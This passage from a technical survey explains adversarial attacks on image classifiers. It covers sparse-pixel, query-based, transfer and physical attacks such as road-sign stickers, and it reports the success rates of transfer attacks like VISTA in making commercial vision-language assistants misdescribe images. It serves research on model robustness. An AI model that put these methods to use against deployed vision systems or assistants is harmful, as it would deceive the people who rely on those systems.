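More recent attacks often start with a full set of k pixels and try to improve it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes such attacks as having two parts, a way of proposing a change and a rule for accepting it.

Sparse-RS (short for random search) does not use the gradient. It begins with k random pixels, swaps some of them for others chosen at random, and gives each new pixel a random extreme colour. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The number of pixels it swaps at once shrinks as the search goes on.

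Sparse PGD uses gradients to choose both which pixels to change and what colours to give them. It gives each pixel a continuous score, changes the pixels with the highest scores, and updates the scores and colours with gradient steps. It accepts every step, even one that weakens the attack, and draws new scores when progress stalls. Its two variants calculate the gradient for the scores differently.

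σ-zero (2025) has no fixed k and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth function, which has a usable gradient, and lowers this together with the loss for the attack. The new values come out of the same optimisation, and those that return to the original drop out of the count.

The usual test of a defence against attacks on k pixels is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines both variants of sparse PGD with Sparse-RS and counts a picture as misclassified if any of the three succeeds. The combination is useful because the attacks fail on different networks. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD, that attack left 75% to 84% of pictures correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 35% and 61%. On the ImageNet network XCiT-S12, however, the better variant of sparse PGD left 30.5% of pictures correctly classified, compared with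 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

### How reliable gradient rankings are

An attack on a few pixels makes large changes to them, and a gradient can estimate the effect of large changes poorly because it describes only small ones. Suppose that raising a black pixel by v changes the margin by −2v + 3v², where v = 1 makes the pixel white. The gradient at v = 0 is −2, so the estimated effect of changing the pixel from black to white is a fall of 2, but the margin actually rises by 1. For a change of 0.1, the estimate is a fall of 0.2, close to the actual fall of 0.17.

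*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a limit for this error. For a colour pixel,

|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ 3λ/2

where λ is the fastest rate at which the pixel's gradient changes as its colour changes. Since λ is hard to calculate, the researchers measured the error directly. They ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks, paused it before steps 100 and 1,000, and tried out individual changes. They then compared the real effects with the gradient's predictions.

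The predicted size of the effect of adding a pixel was nearly useless as a guide to the real effect. Before step 1,000, the two had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.28 on nine of the CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet.

The ranking of pixels to add was also weak. On the four ImageNet networks with some training against attacks, the rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12, and the ranking was least reliable at the top. On two of these networks, the gradient predicted that changing a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but on average the change raised it by 0.02 to 0.05, which slightly hindered the attack. On two CIFAR-10 networks, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% did help, but only about a fifth or a sixth as much as predicted.

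The gradient worked better for deciding which changed pixels to restore and for choosing a pixel's new colour. For restoring pixels, the rank correlation between a pixel's predicted and real contributions was 0.63 to 0.65 on the same four ImageNet networks. For choosing a colour, the signs of a pixel's three gradients point to one of the eight extreme colours. This was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

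Almost no attacks succeeded on the two networks trained against sparse PGD. Both rankings correlated negatively with the pixels' actual influence, so higher-ranked pixels were usually worse choices than lower-ranked ones.

### Five rules and a new attack

The researchers turned these measurements into five rules:

1. Accept a change only if it improves the true loss.
2. Follow the ranking loosely when choosing pixels to add.
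3. Follow the ranking more closely when choosing pixels to restore.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradients, and spend no further steps on colours.
5. Do not propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted another change.

Rules 2 and 3 draw pixels at random, with probability proportional to exp(z/T). Here z is how many standard deviations the pixel's prediction is above the average, and T is the temperature. Lower temperatures favor pixels with high z more strongly. A pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel when T = 4, and 55 times as likely when T = 1.

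At each step, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) swaps some pixels for others, runs the network once forward and once backward, and keeps the new picture only if the loss has improved. It uses T = 4 for adding pixels and T = 1 for restoring them, where a lower T follows the pixel ranking more closely. Following the ranking too closely when adding pixels weakens the attack. With T = 1 for both, the attack failed on 13.0% and 11.0% of pictures on two ImageNet networks, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% for the standard settings.

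The main comparison had 18 tests, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. The table shows six of them by robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The "sparse PGD" column shows the better of that attack's two variants.

| Network and pixel budget | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% |
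| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks, 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks, 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD, 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% |

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one point of it, in 17 of the 18 tests. Its lead was statistically significant in 8 tests, and it was significantly weaker in one, shown in the third row of the table. GRS needs the equivalent of 3 runs of the network per step, while sparse-AutoAttack needs up to 7 across its three attacks. On CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as running all three attacks in full.

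σ-zero's results look poor partly because it minimises the number of changed input values, not pixels, and does not aim for a particular budget. On two of the five ImageNet networks it was level with GRS.

GRS gains much more from checking whether each change helped than from ranking pixels by influence. When it accepted every change without this check, the share of pictures still classified correctly rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. In an earlier version of the attack, using random colours lowered the success rate by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and choosing pixels completely at random lowered it by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

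The researchers can't explain why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on one of the networks trained against sparse PGD, even though the gradient there was misleading by every measure. On XCiT-S12, 26.4% of pictures survived GRS, but only 23.4% survived both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack, so testing with even the strongest single attack overstates how robust that network is.

### Few changes or small changes

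Most of these attacks use extreme colours, so the changed pixels often stand out as specks. The six-pixel classifier from the worked example shows why it is hard to have both few changes and small ones. The attacker has to remove a margin of 0.9, and the most influential pixel has a weight of 4. A limit on how far each pixel can move forces the attacker to use less influential ones:

| Largest change allowed per pixel | Pixels needed to reach the boundary |
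|---|---|
| 0.225 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6 |

People can still recognise an object after a visible change. Papernot and colleagues showed digits altered by JSMA to people recruited online. When the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, people named about 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Beyond that level, the figure fell to 71%. The specks are a bigger problem for an attacker who needs the picture to look untouched.

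SparseFool can limit the size of each change by narrowing the range of valid pixel values. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, Modas and colleagues found that a limit of about 25 levels out of 255 required changing hardly any more pixels than no limit, while tighter limits required changing more. But using the same limit everywhere is a crude way to hide changes, because people notice a slightly wrong pixel much more easily in a clear sky than in grass.

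Croce and Hein therefore set a separate limit for each pixel. They measure how much each colour varies between the pixel and its immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and take the square root of the smaller standard deviation, σ. The new value of colour j in pixel i is

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −κ and κ

where κ sets the overall strength. In an area of uniform colour, σ is zero and the pixel can't change. The same is true along a straight horizontal or vertical edge, where a wrong pixel would be obvious. All three colours share the same λᵢ, so the pixel gets brighter or darker but keeps roughly the same hue.

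Croce and Hein support their claim that the restricted changes are imperceptible with example pictures. In one example, an unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and left obvious specks, while the restricted version changed 2.7% and the result looked untouched. The restriction makes the attack much weaker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, unrestricted CornerSearch reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing up to 10 pixels. The stronger of their two restricted attacks, a version of PGD, reduced it only to 27.6% by changing up to 100 pixels.

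Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use penalties in place of fixed limits. Their attack, ATOS, minimises the sum of three terms: the loss for the target class, a penalty on the number of changes and a penalty on the largest change. For the number of changes, each input value contributes

1 − exp(−δᵢ² / 2σ²)

where σ is now a setting of the attack. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.005 and a change of 0.3 as 0.99, so the total is close to a count of the noticeable changes but still has a gradient. The penalty on the largest change is a smooth approximation of the L∞ size.

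ATOS can also count a pixel's three colours, or a block of neighbouring pixels, as one unit. When the blocks overlap, the changes tend to cluster in one area, which Heshmati and colleagues suggest shows the part of the object the network relies on. They report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That figure isn't comparable with success rates measured under a fixed limit, because penalties don't strictly limit the number or size of the changes.

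## Attacks without access to the model's internals

Outsiders usually can't get a commercial classifier's parameters, so they have to attack it as a black box. Some services return a score for every class, some return only a label, and sometimes the attacker learns nothing until the finished picture is in use. Others fall in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions Google Cloud Vision, which gave confidence scores for a varying number of top labels, and Google Photos, which gave labels without scores.

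### When the attacker sees scores

An attacker who can see the model's output scores can estimate the gradient by finite differences. For Inception v3, estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical. Its attack, zeroth order optimization, solves the same problem as the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack but replaces the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities. Differences between these logarithms equal differences between the logits, so the attacker can recover the logit margin exactly, provided the service doesn't round its scores too much.

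ZOO estimates the influence of 128 randomly chosen values, which takes 256 queries, and then changes those values without first estimating the full gradient. For large pictures, it searches for a perturbation on a grid of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges the result to full size, so it has only 3,072 values to adjust. If that isn't enough, it moves to a finer grid and samples more often from the regions where the perturbation is already large.

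On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO made Inception v3 give a wrong answer 88.9% of the time within 1,500 steps, or about 384,000 queries. The average L2 perturbation was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the Carlini–Wagner attack with full access. Making the model give a chosen wrong answer was much harder. Chen and colleagues tried to get a photograph of a bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed, classified as "grand piano". They first succeeded at step 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries. The attack took about 2,200 more steps when it didn't favor heavily changed regions, and it failed when it didn't gradually move to finer grids.

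Ilyas and colleagues change all the values at once, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Let P be the probability of the target class and u a list of random numbers, one for each input value. Two queries measure how fast P changes in the direction u:

P(x + σu) − P(x − σu) ≈ 2σ(g · u)

where σ is a small number and g · u is the sum of the products gᵢuᵢ. Multiplying each measured rate by its own u and averaging over n random directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

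g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The attack estimates the gradient from 50 queries, two for each of 25 directions, and then takes an ordinary PGD step. The estimate is extremely crude. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the attacker can take more than 10,000 of these steps with the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient, and their errors partly cancel out.

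With an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255, NES made Inception v3 classify 99.2% of 1,000 pictures as a randomly chosen target class. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries.

#### Why larger pictures need more queries

Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of input values, and so quadruples the queries needed for a finite-difference gradient. NES also needs four times as many queries for an estimate of the same quality, because n random directions capture, on average, a share of about n/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of input values. Backpropagation still needs only one backward pass, although the pass takes longer. ZOO avoids many of the extra queries by using a small grid, but a perturbation that works may not exist on that grid, as in the bagel example.

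#### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without gradient estimates. The L∞ version of their attack begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour in each stripe raised or lowered by ε at random. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random square in the picture.
2. For each of the three colours, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
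3. Query the classifier, and keep the new picture only if the margin has fallen.

The squares shrink as the attack goes on. With 10,000 steps available, their area halves eight times, to 1/256 of its initial size. The attack moves every value by the full ε, as the best step under L∞ does, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful L∞ perturbations usually have this form. They chose squares because the filters in convolutional networks, which scan a picture patch by patch, are sensitive to them.

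For untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, Square Attack cut the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with the best recent L∞ attack. On some standard benchmarks, it beat attacks with full access to the model. One advantage is that it doesn't use gradients, so it still works when the model's gradient is useless.

### When the attacker sees only a label

Most small changes leave the label the same, so an attacker who starts from the original picture learns almost nothing from each query. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the classifier already labels wrongly and moves it toward the original. The starting picture is random noise for an untargeted attack and any picture of the target class for a targeted one.

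Each round begins with a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step toward the original and checks again. It discards any step that brings back the correct label. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer do.

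On three ImageNet networks, the median perturbation was larger than DeepFool's but smaller than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings. On ResNet-50, the root-mean-square change was about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image. Someone attacking a real service with ordinary image files would therefore probably need a larger change.

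The walk wastes many queries on bad directions. HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), estimates a good direction from labels alone. *Back in Black* (2021) describes how the attack adds noise until the label changes, then finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the wrongly labelled picture and the original. At the boundary, even tiny changes can flip the label, so the attack queries many slightly noisy copies, adds up the noise from those with the wrong label and subtracts the noise from the rest. The result points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, then searches for the boundary again. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that this method needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks.

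Finding the boundary precisely also uses queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of them by testing two directions at the same distance from the original image. If only one produces a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where either crosses the boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues adapted NES to labels by inventing a substitute for the missing score. They send 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture and measure how consistently the target label comes back. The table compares the results on Inception v3:

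| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong class | 88.9% | Up to about 384,000 |
| NES | All scores | Random target | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | Top label and its score | Random target | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| NES | Top label only | Random target | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 54, and the 50 copies account for nearly all of that difference. The gap between ZOO and NES is harder to interpret because ZOO is designed to keep the perturbation small, while the NES budget of 0.05 per value allows an L2 size of up to 26, more than 20 times ZOO's average.

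When the attacker can see only the top labels and their scores, NES also starts from a picture of the target class. It gradually tightens the limit on the distance from the original picture while keeping the target among the labels returned. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this on one picture against Google Cloud Vision, without knowing its full list of classes. They started with a photograph of a dog and, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, ended with what looked like a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

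### Reusing a picture made for another model

An attacker who can't query the model at all can attack a surrogate model and hope that the altered image also fools the real one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Different models often share weaknesses, for reasons discussed in a later section.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained their surrogates by querying the target:

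1. Collect a small set of pictures, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target model to label them.
3. Train the surrogate on those labels.
4. For each picture, make a copy shifted a little according to the signs of the surrogate's gradient for that label, and add it to the set.
5. Go back to step 2.

The shifted copies show where the surrogate's output changes fastest, which is where labels from the target are most useful. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

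"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" reports attacks on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The researchers uploaded MNIST digits for each service to train on, but couldn't see inside the resulting models. For MetaMind, they built one surrogate from 150 test digits and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. MetaMind's classifier misidentified 84.24% and 78.72% of the FGSM images made on these surrogates with ε = 0.3. The surrogates were 81.2% and 67.0% accurate on ordinary digits, so a surrogate doesn't have to be a good copy to be useful. After only 800 queries, surrogates that classify by adding up weighted pixels produced error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's model and 88.94% on Google's.

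These conditions were easy because the pictures were simple and the budget was large. Chen and colleagues tried the same kind of surrogate attack on another MNIST network to compare it with ZOO. Even with ε = 0.4, FGSM succeeded on only 40.6% of digits, and on 7.5% when it had to make the network output a chosen class. ZOO succeeded on 100% and 98.9%, respectively.

#### Wrong answers transfer more easily than chosen ones

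Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer among five ImageNet networks: three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they altered the pictures to make one network give any wrong class, 61% to 95% also fooled another. When they aimed for a particular class, the other network gave that class only 0% to 4% of the time. Lohn expected this pattern for the "triceratops" picture.

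The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255. Perturbations below 2 levels still fooled the surrogate but didn't transfer well. For targeted attacks with one surrogate, making the perturbation larger didn't help.

Attacking several surrogates together did. For k surrogates, Liu and colleagues average the probabilities they give the target class t and minimise

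−log(α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₖpₖ(t))

where the weights α add up to 1. They attacked four of the networks and tested the pictures on the fifth:

| Network left out | Target class reached | Any wrong class (untargeted attack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

Targeted attacks worked best on the ResNets, perhaps because the surrogates for each ResNet included the other two. The 11% success rate on GoogLeNet may better indicate how often such attacks would work on an unfamiliar model.

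A simplified calculation shows why several surrogates can be better than one. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 3 that is its own, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. The gradients of any two networks then have a cosine of 0.1, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that gradients from different networks were almost at right angles. One surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared part. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates keeps the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the rest to 1.5, which raises the cosine to 0.55. More of the budget then goes into changes that should also work on a fifth network.

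Some of the same pictures also fooled Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and a different set of labels. Of the targeted pictures made with four surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to the real object, and 18% received labels close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a label was unrelated to the object or close to the target.

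### Commercial models that describe pictures

Many commercial models now give written answers to questions about pictures, so researchers have to decide which answers count as misidentification. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by asking each model whether a picture matched a label. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) included both a yes-or-no question and an open one, "What is the main object in this image?", in its tests on GPT-4o, Claude-3.5 and Qwen2-VL. A question that contains the correct label gives the model a hint, so success rates from the two kinds of question aren't directly comparable.

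It is harder to make the model describe something else that the attacker has chosen. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested this on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 pairs of pictures. For one pair, the attack had to make the model describe a scene with a duck as a rusty metal object half under water.

The VISTA attack uses eight surrogates, including several versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Since there is no fixed list of classes, it changes the first picture until the surrogates' internal representations of it resemble those of the second. To find which regions matter, it covers parts of the picture with grey patches, queries a model on each covered version, and gives more of the budget to regions where the answers change most. This is a coarse way to find influential pixels without gradients.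 VISTA-Proxy sends these queries to Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, and never queries the target. VISTA-Victim queries the target 121 times per picture.

The table gives success rates with an L∞ budget of 16/255, including those of two earlier transfer attacks:

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
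| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

With 100 pictures per model, the differences on GPT-5 and Gemini are too small to rank the attacks. The improvement on Claude is far outside the margin of error, and it depends on finding the right regions. Without that step, VISTA-Victim's success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, while on GPT-5 it fell only from 97% to 91%.

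An attack counts as a success here if the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture score at least 0.3 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who checked 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results largely agreed with this test, counting 77.7% as successes compared with 79.3% under the test. But the descriptions often match only loosely. With a threshold of 0.7, VISTA-Victim's success rates drop to 45% on GPT-5, 40% on Gemini and 11% on Claude.

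The budget matters just as much. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 82% of pictures with GPT-5 and 46% with Gemini, and no attack exceeded 5% with Claude. At 4/255, its rates were 26% with GPT-5, 11% with Gemini and 1% with Claude. The pig attack, which had full access to its network, needed only 2/255.

VISTA-Proxy also worked against models that reason at length before answering. It succeeded on 81% of pictures with OpenAI's o3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking mode and 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode.

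### How much protection secrecy gives

Keeping a model secret makes attacks more expensive. Ilyas and colleagues cite a Clarifai service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond the first 2,500. At that rate, the median NES attack would cost about $28 per picture if the service returned full scores and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. A limit on queries can be a bigger obstacle than the price. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, the attack with scores would take 12 days and the label-only attack more than seven years. Newer label-only attacks need fewer queries, so hiding the scores gives less protection against them than against NES.

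A service can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. NES sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, which should stand out if the service compares recent queries from the same customer. Papernot and colleagues agree that a very large number of queries is easy to detect, but they point out that an attacker can spread them over many accounts. Their own attack also needs fewer queries. They used 800 to train a surrogate for Amazon's model, then made attack pictures from 10,000 digits without querying Amazon's model again.

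Query limits and detection cannot stop someone from preparing an attack that sends no queries. VISTA-Proxy sends nothing to GPT-5 until the picture is finished, and its pictures work 93% of the time by the looser test. Secrecy still helps, because the attacker cannot check the result beforehand and must make larger, more visible changes. How well a model resists transfer also depends on the attacks available. FOA-Attack reached its goal on only 20% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while VISTA-Proxy reached 64% with no more access to the model.

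## Printed images and physical objects

The attacks described so far end with an image file that the attacker gives to the classifier. A camera in a car or on a street takes its own pictures, so the attacker has to change what the camera sees. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties:

- The camera's distance and angle keep changing, and so do the light and the weather.
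- The attacker can alter the surface of an object but not the background behind it.
- The camera may not register very small changes.
- Printers can't produce every colour, and they get others slightly wrong.

An attacker who can reach the camera can alter it instead of the objects. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera.

### Photographs of printouts

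Some perturbations still cause misidentification after an image is printed and photographed, even if they weren't specially designed to. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight above them in normal indoor light. A program cropped and straightened the photographs, and Inception v3 classified them. Each test used 102 pictures.

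The table shows Inception's accuracy with an L∞ budget of 16 levels out of 255. The last column comes from separate tests that used only pictures where the attack had already caused a misclassification with at least 80% confidence on the digital file.

| Attack | Files | Photographs | Photographs of confident successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
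| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

In the tests with randomly chosen pictures, accuracy on photographs of the unaltered pictures was 71% to 80%. FGSM was the weakest attack on image files but the strongest on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Testing only pictures whose altered files had fooled the classifier with high confidence helped FGSM but not the iterative attacks, perhaps because the iterative attacks reach high confidence through very fine adjustments.

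In a further test on image files, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful attacks by FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, include the changing conditions in the attack itself. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered picture or object that works on average across many simulated views:

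maximise over x′: average over v of [ log p_t(v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

Here v is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and v(x′) is the image the classifier receives. The first term is the log-probability of the target class t. The second penalises visible differences, where d is the distance in a colour space designed to match human perception and λ is the weight of the penalty. At each step, the program draws a new set of transformations, calculates the gradient for each view, averages the gradients and takes a PGD step.

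Averaging over views can change which points on an object are worth altering. Suppose brightening point A changes the target's log-probability at rates of 4, −3 and −1 in three views, while brightening point B changes it at a rate of 1 in all three. An attacker who considered only the first view would alter A. An attack that averages over the three views alters B, because A's average influence is 0 and B's is 1.

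For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture, the colour pattern on its surface. In a simple simulation, each pixel of a view is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. The influence of a texture value is therefore the sum of the influences of the pixels it contributes to, each multiplied by the value's weight in that pixel. A value on the far side of the object has no influence in that view.

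Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class. Over 1,000 random transformations per picture, Inception v3 classified them as the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the figure was 83.4%.

They then 3D-printed two objects in colour. To allow for the real world, the simulation varied the overall brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and the strength of each colour by 0.7 to 1.3. It also included camera noise and every possible rotation. Inception v3 had classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time. The table gives its answers for 100 photographs of each altered object, taken from many angles:

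| Object and target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The other wrong answers were often close to the target. For the turtle, the most common after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster".

Robustness to a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method does not guarantee that the attack will work outside the range it simulates. For the printed objects, the longest simulated camera distance was only 20% greater than the shortest, so the turtle's 82% result is weak evidence of how well the pattern would work from across a street.

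### Glasses and patches

An attacker who controls only part of the scene can make large changes there. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system identify the wearer as another person of the attacker's choice. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attack minimised the average loss over a set of portraits, so one pattern had to work on all of them. The portraits all showed the face from the front, and Eykholt and colleagues note that pose, distance and lighting varied little.

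To get colours that a printer could reproduce, Sharif and colleagues also used a non-printability score:

score = Σ_c Π_q |c − q|

where c runs over the colours in the pattern and q over the colours the printer can make. If the printer can make a colour exactly, one of the differences is zero and that colour adds nothing to the score.

An adversarial patch takes this further, since it doesn't have to belong to a particular object. Let M be a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let p be the patch's pattern. The altered picture is

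x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

An adversarial patch can use any colours, but the rest of the picture stays the same. Brown and colleagues, who introduced these patches in 2017, made them with expectation over transformation. The attacker averages over different pictures, positions and viewing conditions, so a single printed patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. A patch is therefore similar to a universal perturbation, except that it makes large changes in one area instead of small changes everywhere. People can easily see it, but they may take it for a sticker or a decoration.

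### Stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They chose the positions in two stages:

1. Run the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in the areas where they have the most effect.
2. Place a mask over those areas, shaped to look like graffiti, and run the attack again inside it with an L2 penalty.

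Both stages averaged the loss over photographs of real signs, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and over simulated variations. The researchers included the photographs because simulations can miss physical effects. They also used the non-printability score.

The final perturbation was a few black and white stickers. The classifier assigned the target class to all the test photographs and to 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a car driving towards the sign. On a second classifier, a sticker attack succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames.

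The researchers had built and trained both classifiers themselves, and had full access to them. Each classifier received a picture cropped to the sign. A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, usually with an object detector, which locates objects as well as naming them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputes that the stickers would work on detectors, and *Adversarial camera stickers* describes that paper's result as showing that leading detectors resisted them. But a later attack, ShapeShifter, which also averages over transformations, made the detector Faster R-CNN consistently mistake stop signs for other objects.

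### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs, designed without access to the sign reader's model, consistently fooled one commercial sign reader in real driving. This doesn't establish that such attacks work on cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the US. The attacks were meant to hide signs from the car rather than make them look like different signs.

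The researchers rebuilt the attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used two surrogate models to generate the stickers. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph in bright sunlight on the roof of a parking structure. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. They tested each combination three times.

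The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful combinations were on the same car's stop sign reader, and none of the attacks hid the speed limit sign from that car.

#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think memory is one major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

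If a car remembers the signs it has detected, a sticker meant to hide a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the fake sign only has to work once. If it has an independent 10% chance of being detected at each of the ten moments, it has a 65% chance of being detected at least once.

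Some attacks had success rates between about 50% and 90% by earlier measures, but 6.6% or less by measures that accounted for memory, even with full access to the model. Memory can't explain all the failures on the road, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign reader, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember signs. Poor transfer from the surrogate models is another likely reason.

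#### Other ways to alter a sign

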